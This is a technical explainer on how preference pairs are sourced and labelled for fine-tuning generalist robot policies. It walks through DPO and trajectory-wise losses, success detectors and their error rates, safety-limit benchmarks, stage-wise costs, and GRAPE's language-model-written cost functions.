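# Where preference pairs come from when aligning generalist robot policies

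## What a preference pair is and how a robot policy learns from it

A generalist robot policy is a model, pretrained on many tasks, that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers train it mostly to imitate recordings of people steering robots, then fine-tune it for the work they want done. One way to fine-tune it is with preference pairs, each of which holds two behaviours for the same task, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Training shifts the policy towards the preferred behaviour relative to the rejected one. The technique comes from language models, where the two items are pieces of text that a reader can compare in a minute. Robot attempts are harder to compare because they can differ in speed, in how close the arm came to a glass, and in whether the object reached its destination. The person or system that decides which of these differences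 count is called the label source.

In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm put a grape in a bowl. After imitation training alone, the policy grasped the grape in six of ten attempts and got it into the bowl in five. Matching each of the five successes with each of the five failures would give 25 possible preference pairs.

### Policies and rollouts

Many current generalist policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build them by further training a vision-language model, which already connects images with text, to output motion. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's most capable VLA in November 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence in more detail. This model has about five billion parameters, including 860 million in a separate network that produces the movement.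 It takes up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction, and computes an action chunk, which is a sequence of 50 motor commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer chunk. Most of the company's robots run at 50 commands a second, so a whole chunk covers one second of movement.

Policies differ in how they generate actions. OpenVLA, the open-source VLA that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, divides the range of possible movements into a small set of tokens and picks among them much as a language model picks words. A diffusion policy starts from random noise in the shape of an action chunk and removes the noise in a fixed number of steps. A flow-matching policy also starts from noise, but its network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which to move the noisy values towards a usable chunk. π0.7 is a flow-matching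 policy and takes five such steps. These differences matter because preference training depends on how probable an action was under the policy. A token policy outputs that probability directly, but diffusion and flow-matching policies do not, so they need a workaround.

A rollout, also called a trajectory, is a recording of every observation and action in one attempt by the policy at a task. In the grape task, it starts with the arm's first movement, covers reaching, gripping and carrying, and ends when the gripper opens or somebody stops the robot.

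### Why imitation leaves room for preferences

Imitation training takes each recorded moment and raises the probability of the action that the demonstrator took there. Written as a loss, a number that training pushes down, it is

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)$$

Here $q$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at that step, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action. $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights.

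Zhang and colleagues criticise this loss on two grounds. First, it uses only successful recordings. A policy trained on recordings of grapes being placed well has no example of a gripper closing a centimetre too early, and nothing in training marks that movement as worse than any other. Second, the demonstrators worked to different standards. One hurries, another keeps well clear of the crockery, and the recordings are not labelled with what each demonstrator was trying to do.

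Ai and colleagues report a related problem, which is that a policy trained naively on data of mixed strategy and quality averages the different ways of doing a task and does it worse. Diffusion and flow-matching policies can keep these ways separate, but then they reproduce the whole mixture. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) used a simulated arm that could pass a set of obstacles on the left or the right, and they wanted it to pass on the left. The pretrained policy did this in about 20% of attempts, and in 88% after fine-tuning on correctly labelled pairs. The pretrained policy could already pass on the left, but imitation had not trained it to favour that side.

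A policy can also learn from failures without preference pairs. Ai and colleagues kept the imitation loss and trained on both successes and failures, but in the prompt they tagged each episode with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mark for mistakes. At run time, they set the prompt to quality 5 and no mistakes. This works well, and removing the tags made the policy worse on every task in their comparison. But people had to score each episode on a fixed scale and mark its mistakes, whereas for a preference pair they only have to judge which of two attempts is better.

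### From a comparison to a loss

The usual way to turn such verdicts into mathematics is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a score $s$ and sets the probability that item A beats item B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The probability that the higher-scoring option is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when the gap is 3.

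Developers of language models used to fit these scores with a separate reward model and then train the policy against it by reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, begins with a policy that should earn a high reward $r$ without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference policy is the frozen copy from which fine-tuning starts. A number $\beta > 0$ sets the price of straying. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ under these terms has an exact formula:

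$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So the policy itself contains the scores: a response has a high score if the policy makes it much more likely than the reference policy did. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and $Z(x)$ cancels, because both items in a pair answer the same prompt. What remains is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss for a preferred item $y_w$ and a rejected item $y_l$:

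$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. It grows when the policy assigns more probability to the preferred item or less to the rejected one, relative to the reference policy.

Trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced with GRAPE, puts whole rollouts in the place of $y_w$ and $y_l$. Both rollouts must have the same instruction and the same initial state. The probability of a rollout's actions is the product of the probabilities at its steps, so the logarithm turns into a sum. For a rollout of $T$ steps, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy is

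$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the action at step $t$. The TPO loss is the DPO loss with one such sum for the preferred rollout and one for the rejected rollout.

Suppose that each attempt at the grape task has just three steps, and that some training has already taken place. The numbers are invented.

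| Step | Preferred rollout: probability under reference → policy | Log-ratio | Rejected rollout: probability under reference → policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.20 → 0.30 | +0.405 | 0.25 → 0.20 | −0.223 |
| Grip | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0 |
| Release | 0.20 → 0.24 | +0.182 | 0.30 → 0.15 | −0.693 |
| Sum | | +0.588 | | −0.916 |

With $\beta = 1$, the margin is 0.588 + 0.916 = 1.504. The policy's implied probability that the preferred rollout wins is $\sigma(1.504)$, or 82%, and the loss is 0.20. Before training, the policy and reference policy were identical, so every log-ratio was zero, the implied probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69. With a smaller $\beta$, the same shift in the policy produces a smaller margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Vatsa and colleagues used on two of their five tasks, the margin is 0.15 and the loss is still 0.62, so the policy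 has to move much further from the reference before the pair has little further effect on training.

Policies that start from noise need a substitute for the log-probabilities. Vatsa and colleagues add up log-ratios over the denoising steps inside each action. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with flow matching and uses the network's prediction error on an action chunk. It treats the chunk as having become more likely if the policy predicts the chunk's velocities with less error than the reference policy does. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) averages over steps in TPO, where Zhang and colleagues sum. Averaging cuts the margin in the example to a third and stops a long rollout from counting for more merely because it has more steps.

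### Which rollout won, and nothing else

The label only determines which rollout is $w$ and which is $l$ in the loss. Swapping them changes the sign of the margin. The loss does not include the reason for the preference or how strong it is.

In one pair, the preferred rollout puts the grape in the bowl and the rejected rollout crushes it. In another, both rollouts put the grape in the bowl, but the preferred one took nine seconds and the rejected one took ten. At the start of training, both pairs have a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the factor that scales each pair's update, which is $\sigma$ of the negative margin. This is one half for every pair at the start, so both pairs have the same weight in the first update. How far an update then moves the policy depends on how the actions in the two rollouts differ, not on how much better one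 result was.

Disagreement among annotators can indirectly show how strong a preference is. If a hundred people compared the same two rollouts and seventy chose A, the Bradley-Terry model would give a score gap of about 0.85, and a closer split would give a smaller gap. A cost function or an automatic success check usually returns the same result every time it runs, so a narrow win is treated the same as a decisive one. Some variants of DPO use preference strength, which the standard loss cannot take into account. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, works with annotations that record the degree of a preference as well as its direction.

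A label on a whole rollout also doesn't identify which step was responsible for it. TPO sums over the steps, so training affects all of them. In one rollout, the gripper might knock the bowl, fumble the grape, recover and place it. If this rollout beats one that ends with the grape on the floor, training favours the knock and the fumble along with the recovery. Similarly, if a rollout wins because a badly released grape happens to bounce into the bowl, training favours the bad release.

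The loss fixes the likelihood of the two rollouts only relative to each other. In the worked example, log-ratios of −1.0 and −2.504 would give the same margin of 1.504, but the policy would be less likely than the reference policy to produce either rollout, including the good one. Wu and colleagues identify this as a weakness of plain DPO on robots, because the probability lost by both rollouts may move to actions that resemble neither.

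The labels therefore define what counts as "better". Zhang and colleagues showed this by training three versions of one policy with the same loss and changing only the criterion for labelling. On the real robot, the version trained on safety labels collided in 30% of attempts and took 146 steps on average, while the version trained on efficiency labels collided in 58% and took 126 steps. The two succeeded in 54% and 52% of attempts, respectively, so success rate alone would hardly have distinguished them.

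### Producing, labelling and comparing behaviours

A developer can make three decisions about preference data separately: who or what produces the two behaviours, which label source chooses between them, and whether the unit of comparison is a whole rollout, one stage of it, or a single action chunk. Descriptions of preference data often don't distinguish between these decisions.

In GRAPE, the policy produces both behaviours, a computed score determines which is preferred, and the comparison is between whole rollouts. In FlowPRO, the policy produces only the rejected behaviour. When it goes wrong, a human operator takes over from a slightly earlier point and demonstrates the preferred behaviour. The decision to intervene serves as the label, so nobody compares the two recordings afterwards. Wu and colleagues then cut the recordings into action chunks and train on those.

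What a policy can learn from a preference pair depends on who produced the behaviours in it. Training on rankings of the policy's own attempts makes some of its existing behaviours more common and others rarer. A human correction can contain a movement that the policy would almost never have made. If a system trained on human corrections does better than one trained on ranked attempts, the improvement may therefore come mostly from the new movements rather than the labels.

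The choice of what to compare depends partly on how much work labelling takes. Vatsa and colleagues note that labelling individual actions is laborious and that judging whole rollouts is more practical. To train on single actions anyway, they assume that each action in the winning rollout is probably better than the action at the same step of the losing one. This assumption is often false, as the fumbled grape shows. Xu and colleagues instead split a rollout into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing, and compare two attempts at a stage only if the stage before it succeeded. An attempt that gripped the grape well and then dropped it can win the comparison for grasping and lose the one for placing. This method requires somebody to write rules for where each stage ends and what counts as doing it well.

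### Random and systematic errors

Every label source makes mistakes, and the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number.

Random label noise consists of labels that are wrong by chance, with no pattern across pairs. For example, a tired annotator might watch two attempts at the grape task and press the wrong key. If this happens in one pair out of ten, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by about nine to one for every kind of behaviour, given enough pairs. Vatsa and colleagues simulated this noise by inverting the labels of randomly chosen pairs. They sometimes call the result systematic, but the inverted pairs shared no pattern.

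Systematic label error means that labels are wrong in the same direction for a whole class of behaviours. For example, an automatic check might use a camera above the table and count the grape as delivered whenever its image lies inside the rim of the bowl. A gripper that holds the grape over the bowl and never opens passes this check every time, so its rollouts are labelled better than any that fail the check. Collecting more pairs with the same check reinforces the hovering instead of correcting it. An audit of a hundred randomly chosen labels could find the same error rate, say 5%, whether the errors are random or systematic, but the resulting policies could behave very differently.

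To label preference pairs, some developers of robot policies have checked whether each attempt succeeded or scored attempts with a cost function written by a language model. Others have asked people to rank, select or correct attempts, or have used other learned models to judge a recording or predict how an action will turn out.

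## Pairs ranked by task success, for whole attempts and for stages

The easiest way to get a preference pair is to run the policy several times on one task from the same starting arrangement, then pair a successful attempt with a failed one. Nobody has to demonstrate anything, and labelling takes one yes-or-no decision per attempt. For GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 15 real-robot tasks five times and kept 30 of the 75 rollouts, enough for one pair per task. They ranked the attempts by a score that included more than success. In simulation, ranking by the full score produced a better policy than randomly pairing successes with failures.

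### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

In simulation, a program reads the objects' positions and tests a condition. Xu and colleagues count a pick-and-place attempt as successful when the gripper has released the object and the object stays in the goal region. The check takes almost no computation and makes no perception errors, but someone has to choose the condition. The evaluation in *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on training robots with rewards computed from video, counts an attempt as successful if the condition holds at any moment. An arm that puts a grape in a bowl and then tips the bowl over would therefore succeed, though it would fail a check on the last frame.

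On a real robot, a person can judge the outcome. Someone often has to reset the objects between attempts anyway, so recording the result adds little work. A rule can replace the person when the outcome is easy to measure. The real-robot trials in *SOLE-R1* used criteria such as whether a drawer had closed to within a tolerance.

A simpler check uses only the robot's own joint readings. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied the errors of such a check in simulation, where two robot arms handed over a cube or inserted a peg. Bedi shifted the objects and varied their friction to provoke failures. The check accepted 500 attempts at each task, but 47.6% of the accepted cube transfers and 31.8% of the accepted insertions had failed. Because the test was designed to produce failures, these rates don't estimate how often a working robot would record a failure as a success.

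Bedi also trained classifiers to find the false successes afterwards. A classifier that used joint velocities caught 97% of them for the cube but only 65% for the peg, where one that used the final camera image caught 94%. The joint-velocity results are optimistic because the simulated sensors had no noise and the differences that revealed the failures were about one part in a thousand.

### How often automatic detectors are wrong

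Many developers now show a vision-language model a recording of the attempt and the instruction, and ask whether the robot completed the task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets, 12 of which came from real robots. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on true successes and its accuracy on true failures, so random guessing scores 50%.

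The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, reached 77%. Detectors did well when an object's new position showed the outcome. They did badly when the outcome depended on contact, and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that require precise contact between parts. Cropping the video to the region that shows the outcome raised the best detector's average by 2.3 points. Gemma 4, the only model whose reasoning the researchers read, tended to classify attempts as successful when the evidence was ambiguous.

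A detector can do much better on the robot it was built for. *RoboJev* (2026) describes one with 95.2% balanced accuracy on held-out recordings from the SO-101, a low-cost arm. The best general-purpose model scored 78% on the SO-101 recordings in FailBench, but those are different recordings, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. In one of the unfamiliar settings that RoboJev's developers tested, however, the model they started from ranked outcomes slightly better than their detector did. Five other specialised detectors scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest in tests by Navasardyan and colleagues. A developer therefore needs to label some attempts by hand before relying on a published accuracy for a new robot.

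The same detector accuracy also produces very different pairs depending on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a detector correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, with independent errors. If the policy succeeds in half its attempts, about 59% of the resulting pairs contain a real success marked as preferred and a real failure marked as rejected. About 35% contain two attempts with the same outcome, and about 5% have the failure marked as preferred and the success as rejected.

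If the policy succeeds in 95% of attempts, only 15% of the pairs are correct. About 84% contain two successes, one of which the detector misclassified as a failure. Real failures are so rare that the detector's false alarms outnumber them by more than five to one. A detector biased towards predicting success raises fewer false alarms, but it also misses more of the few real failures.

Developers can adjust whether a success detector errs toward accepting failures or rejecting successes. In *VLAW* (2026), a small vision-language model accepted too many failed attempts when it answered yes or no. The researchers instead accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false successes. A strict threshold also excludes some good rollouts. A system that trains only on successes merely loses those rollouts, but in preference data they can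 end up as the rejected examples. Labeling attempts as failures only below a second, lower threshold would avoid this by leaving doubtful attempts out of both groups.

### How many tasks yield a pair

Even with perfect labels, a task yields a pair only if its attempts include both outcomes. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of getting at least one of each is

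$$P(\text{pair}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate $p$ | 5 attempts | 8 attempts | 20 attempts | Average attempts per task that yields a pair, in groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 88% | 12 |
| 30% | 83% | 94% | over 99% | 6 |
| 50% | 94% | 99% | over 99% | 5 |
| 90% | 41% | 57% | 88% | 12 |
| 95% | 23% | 34% | 64% | 22 |
| 99% | 5% | 8% | 18% | 102 |

Usable pairs therefore become scarcer as the policy improves. Raising the success rate from 50% to 95% roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed for each usable task, and raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies that number by almost five. A developer could reuse failures from an earlier, weaker version of the policy, but training would then suppress behaviour that the current version has mostly stopped producing.

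Whether a policy yields pairs depends on its success rate for each task and starting arrangement, not on its average success rate. A policy that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half averages 50% but yields no pairs.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when it compares a group of attempts from one start and rewards only success. The method in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) discards any starting situation in which every attempt got the same result and draws another. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Prism-GRPO* that, at a success rate of 10% or 90%, this takes 1.76 times as many attempts as keeping every group when groups have eight attempts, and 2.91 times as many when they have four.

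When every attempt fails, a developer can still build pairs but needs a criterion other than success to choose the preferred behaviour. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) does this while a robot retries a task. It trains a critic, a model that estimates how promising a situation is, and uses the action chunks in the failed attempt over which the estimate fell most as the rejected examples. The policy then proposes alternatives from the same situation, and the ones the critic scores highest become the preferred examples, although the robot has never carried them out.

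On six simulated tasks with up to five attempts each, the full method succeeded in 63.4% of episodes, compared with 47.0% for a single attempt and 59.1% for plain retrying. Most of the gain over a single attempt came from more attempts. The remaining 4.3 points also include the effect of small random movements that Hao and colleagues added during retries.

### What a success label leaves out

A success label sorts attempts into successes and failures but doesn't rank the attempts within each group. Two successes tie even if one took twice as long. If the task is to put a grape in a bowl, an attempt that sets the grape down just beside the bowl ties with one that sweeps the bowl off the table. Every success also ranks above every failure, so a successful attempt that knocks over a glass on the way to the bowl ranks above a careful one that misses by a centimetre.

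*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successful rollouts involve this sort of carelessness, by checking simulated rollouts against eight kinds of limit. A rollout counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, an object the robot should leave alone moves more than 5 millimetres, or a held object tilts more than 15 degrees on a task where it should stay level. Some of these limits are strict (a 5-millimetre nudge is often harmless), so the absolute rates depend on the chosen thresholds.

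On LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, but each of the 15 broke a limit in 18% to 28% of its rollouts. On RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful rollouts broke a limit. Among the five kitchen policies with the same starting arrangements, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe rollouts stayed between 49% and 52%.

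Success labels carry some information about safety. Across 18,000 rollouts, 58% of failures and 22% of successes broke a limit. If a developer drew one success and one failure independently from rollouts with these rates, only the failure would have broken a limit in about 45% of pairs, and only the success in about 9%. In the rest, both or neither would have. On average, then, training on success pairs should favour safer behaviour, but it can't do much for a policy that nearly always succeeds, because there are too few failures to form pairs.

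Fan and colleagues showed this with π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. They ran it eight times from each of 200 starting arrangements in LIBERO, and 1,577 of the 1,600 attempts succeeded. The 23 failures could have provided success-failure pairs for at most 23 of the 200 arrangements. But 202 of the successes were unsafe, almost always because the arm had moved a neighbouring object, and 170 of those shared a starting arrangement with a safe success. Pairing safe successes with unsafe ones produced 607 pairs.

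They fine-tuned on these pairs with a version of DPO for flow-matching policies and tested on 200 new starting arrangements. The original policy had 30 unsafe episodes. Three training runs with different random seeds reduced that to 11, 21 and 23, while the average success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training the policy to imitate randomly chosen safe successes only reduced it to 28, so the contrast with unsafe attempts probably helped. The evidence covers one policy, ten tasks and mostly one kind of violation. A starting arrangement also has to produce both safe and unsafe attempts to yield a pair. On one task, three arrangements produced unsafe successes but no safe ones, so they contributed nothing.

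A compromise is to keep success as the main criterion and use quality only to break ties. Deng and colleagues score each attempt as

$$R = \text{success} + \lambda q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

where success is 0 or 1 and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the robot carried out the task. In their main experiments, $q$ depends on the largest force on any object other than the target, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Failures then score between 0 and 0.2, and successes between 1 and 1.2. Groups with a uniform outcome become usable, and on four simulated two-armed tasks the method reached target success rates with up to 56% fewer attempts. Deng and colleagues used the score for reinforcement learning, but the same ordering could rank preference pairs. It would still place the careless success above the careful near miss.

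### Splitting an attempt into stages

A near miss usually consists of several things done well and one done badly, which is why Xu and colleagues score the stages of a rollout separately in STARE-VLA. For pick-and-place tasks, their rules work as follows:

| Stage | The stage ends when | Cost: average over the stage of |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | the gripper touches the object | distance from gripper to object |
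| Grasp | the object rises above a small height | distance from gripper to the intended grasp point |
| Transport | the object comes within a set distance of the goal | distance from object to goal |
| Place | the gripper has released the object and it rests in the goal region | distance from object to goal |

Other tasks use different stages. Standing a peg upright, for instance, consists of reach, grasp, lift and upright, and the cost of the last stage is the angle between the peg and the vertical. Each of these hand-written costs has the form

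$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t} d_k(t)$$

where $T_k$ is the number of steps in stage $k$ and $d_k(t)$ is the distance or angle at step $t$. Lower is better.

Two attempts can be compared at a stage only if both completed the previous one. Suppose one attempt delivers the grape, a second drops it on the way and a third never grips it. The first and second can be compared at reach, grasp and transport, but the first and third only at reach and grasp. Without this rule, whatever the arm did after missing the grape in the third attempt would count as a badly executed transport.

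Stage labels could also provide more pairs when success rates are low. For example, a policy might always reach the grape, grip it in half its attempts and deliver it in a tenth of those. Its overall success rate would be 5%, so five attempts would include both a success and a failure only 23% of the time, but they would include both a successful and a failed grasp 94% of the time.

Xu and colleagues didn't collect their data this way. Although they describe stage-by-stage preferences, the algorithm they print starts with pairs of one successful and one failed rollout, and the successful rollout is the preferred one at every stage. The cost enters only as an adjustment to the margin:

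$$m_k = \beta\left[(q_k^{+} - q_k^{-}) - \lambda(\ell_k^{+} - \ell_k^{-})\right]$$

Here $q_k$ is the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy over the steps of stage $k$, the plus sign marks the successful rollout, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost. The costs come from the recordings and don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they change only the size of an update, through the factor $\sigma(-m_k)$, and not its direction.

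As printed, the formula makes training push harder towards the successful rollout in stages where it did worse. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero. With $\beta = 1$, if the successful rollout was better at a stage by a weighted cost of 0.5, the margin is 0.5 and the factor is 0.38, compared with 0.62 if it was worse by the same amount. Xu and colleagues say the adjustment should focus updates on the stages where the two rollouts differ most, but that would need the opposite sign when the successful rollout is the better one. Their code may differ from the formula.

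A simpler part of the design, how the loss is averaged, may matter more. The paper's version of plain TPO averages over steps, so a grasp that takes 4 of 40 steps gets a tenth of the weight. The stage-wise loss averages within each stage and then across stages, so with four stages the same grasp gets a quarter.

The costs would also be an imperfect way to choose winners. They are averages, so extra time near the target lowers them. An object that passes through distances of 10, 5 and 0 centimetres has a placing cost of 5, but if it also spends four extra steps at 1 centimetre, the cost falls to 2.7. A detour around a glass raises the transport cost, and no term measures collisions or force.

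### What the stage-wise loss changed

Xu and colleagues tested the preference step on OpenVLA and π0.5, using two simulated benchmarks with four tasks each. In SimplerEnv, the robot moves household objects and stacks blocks. In ManiSkill3, it also pushes and pulls objects and stands them upright. Training used 50 pairs per task. On SimplerEnv, the rollouts in these pairs came from Octo, an older generalist policy, rather than from the policy being trained. The table gives average success rates.

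| Policy and benchmark | Imitation only | Plain TPO | Stage-wise TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

Xu and colleagues label the plain TPO results "GRAPE", but both preference methods used the same success-failure pairs. The comparison therefore tests only the loss and doesn't show how well GRAPE's own way of ranking rollouts works.

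The stage-wise loss did better in all four comparisons, though mostly by a few points. With 300 trials per task, the 2.8-point gain for OpenVLA on ManiSkill3 is less than two standard errors. The 7.7-point gain on SimplerEnv is much larger than chance would explain, but over two thirds of it comes from the task of stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. Stacking depends on a precise grip and release. Among individual stages, success also improved most in grasping and in placing or uprighting, which fits the idea that these short stages had too little weight before.

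π0.5 performed worse after plain TPO than after imitation alone on both benchmarks, so correct success labels don't guarantee an improvement. For both preference methods, Xu and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a 50,000-step run and reported the best. This treats the two methods equally but probably overstates the performance of both.

Xu and colleagues report much higher figures for OpenVLA, 98.0% on SimplerEnv and 96.4% on ManiSkill3, after a further phase of online reinforcement learning. In that phase, the policy trains in the simulator for 600,000 steps and receives a reward for progress within each stage. The same online training without any preference step reached 94.6% and 93.4%, so the pairs account for at most about three points of the final result.

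### What replaces the simulator on a real robot

All of these experiments took place in simulation, where the rules can use exact positions. Fan and colleagues examined what a real robot would need to measure in place of the signals behind their safety limits. STARE-VLA uses several of the same signals.

| Signal from the simulator | Use in the stage rules | Possible replacement on a real robot |
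|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | reach and grasp costs | joint angles and the arm's known geometry |
| Contact between gripper and object | end of reach | the gripper's own object sensor, or finger width combined with grip force |
| Height of the object | end of grasp | gripper height above the table, valid only while the grip holds |
| Object and goal positions | all the distance costs, end of transport and place | motion capture, printed markers or several cameras |
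| Orientation of the object | cost of uprighting | wrist orientation while the grip is rigid, otherwise cameras |

Tracking a free object is the hardest of these, because no sensor on the arm's joints registers where the object is. Tracking errors also affect where a stage begins. In Xu and colleagues' detailed definitions, the reach stage ends and the grasp stage begins when the gripper is within one object length of the object. For the 3-centimetre blocks in SimplerEnv, a tracking error of 1 centimetre would be a third of that distance. The grasp stage ends once the object has been lifted a small height, so a noisy reading could register a lift while the block was still on the table.

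People can instead make some of these judgements from video. In a small trial on an SO-101 arm, one of Fan's team watched 40 pick-and-place attempts and marked whether each succeeded, whether the object slipped and whether anything else moved. Twenty-six attempts succeeded, but in four of those the object slipped or fell from the gripper too early and landed in the box anyway. Judged by success alone, all four would have counted as good examples, whereas a label for the grip would have separated them from the other successes.

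## Stage-wise cost functions written by a language model: the GRAPE pipeline

Stage rules like those in STARE-VLA require a programmer to write new ones for every new kind of task. GRAPE, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues released in November 2024 and presented at the robotics conference ICRA 2026, uses a language model instead. A developer supplies the instruction, a picture of the scene and an objective such as safety or speed. The model then writes a stage-wise cost function, which is code that scores each stage of an attempt, with lower scores being better.

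### Costs on keypoints

The idea comes from robot planning. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes tasks through keypoints, which are 3D points that matter for the task, such as the handle and spout of a teapot. A constraint is a short Python function that takes the keypoints' coordinates and returns a number, and it holds when that number is zero or less. Pouring tea has three stages: grasping the handle, bringing the spout over the cup and tilting the pot. Some constraints must hold at the end of a stage, such as the spout being above the cup, and others must hold throughout it, such as the pot staying upright on the way.

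Pretrained models supply both the keypoints and the constraints. Two vision models, DINOv2 and Segment Anything, find the objects in a camera image and propose points on them. The software draws a number on each point, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, writes the constraints as functions. GPT-4o can refer to points by number, as in "the distance between point 3 and point 7", so it doesn't have to estimate their positions. A separate tracker fills in the coordinates while the robot moves. About ten times a second, an optimiser looks for arm movements that satisfy the constraints.

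Huang and colleagues also compared automatically generated constraints with constraints that people had annotated. Over seven tasks with ten trials each, their robots succeeded in 44.3% of trials with the generated constraints and 68.6% with the annotated ones. Both versions used the same tracker and optimiser, so the gap of 24 points comes mainly from the proposed keypoints and GPT-4o's code. Typical mistakes were a missing keypoint or a function that referred to the wrong one. When the robot folded clothes, GPT-4o sometimes left out steps that the operator expected. The tracker caused the largest share of failures overall, because objects kept blocking the cameras' view of the points.

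GRAPE uses the same kind of code to score attempts that have already finished. If a planner aims for the wrong keypoint, the arm visibly goes to the wrong place, but a scoring function with the same mistake returns a plausible number and can misrank the attempts without anyone noticing. But ranking tolerates some errors that would ruin a plan, such as one that adds the same amount to every attempt's total cost, since this leaves the order unchanged.

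### From an instruction to a cost for each stage

The pipeline starts with rollouts from a version of OpenVLA that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned by imitation. For the hardware experiments, they used 320 demonstrations of picking and placing objects, pressing buttons and knocking things over. The fine-tuned policy then attempted each task five times.

For the real robot, a vision-language model called HAMSTER receives the instruction and an image of the starting scene. It returns a list of stages and the points that separate them. The pipeline uses these to cut each recording into segments. For example, the stages of putting a grape on a plate are grasping the grape, moving it to the plate and placing it there. Segment Anything, combined with DINOv2 or with a version that finds objects by name, then locates the keypoints.

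GPT-4o writes the cost functions from a prompt that includes a worked example of putting a carrot on a plate. The prompt specifies path constraints, which concern the arm's route, and collision constraints. As in ReKep, every function takes the gripper's position and the keypoints and returns a number. For example, one function for the grasping stage of the grape task returns the distance between the gripper and the grape.

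The pipeline combines the functions for stage $i$ into one cost:

$$C_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\max\left(0,\; c_{ij} - \tau_{ij}\right)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the value the $j$-th function returns, $w_{ij}$ is its weight and $\tau_{ij}$ is a tolerance. A function adds to the cost only when its value exceeds the tolerance. If the tolerance for closeness to obstacles is high, narrowly missing a glass adds nothing to the cost, but a developer can lower the tolerance to penalize near misses. Zhang and colleagues list this tuning among GRAPE's limitations because it takes expertise and can bring in the developer's own biases. Through this tuning, a person still partly decides which rollouts count as better, even though nobody labels them individually.

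### The three parts of the score

The stage costs combine into what Zhang and colleagues call the external reward. For a rollout $\zeta$ with $S$ stages, it is

$$R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta) = \prod_{i=1}^{S} e^{-C_i} = e^{-(C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_S)}$$

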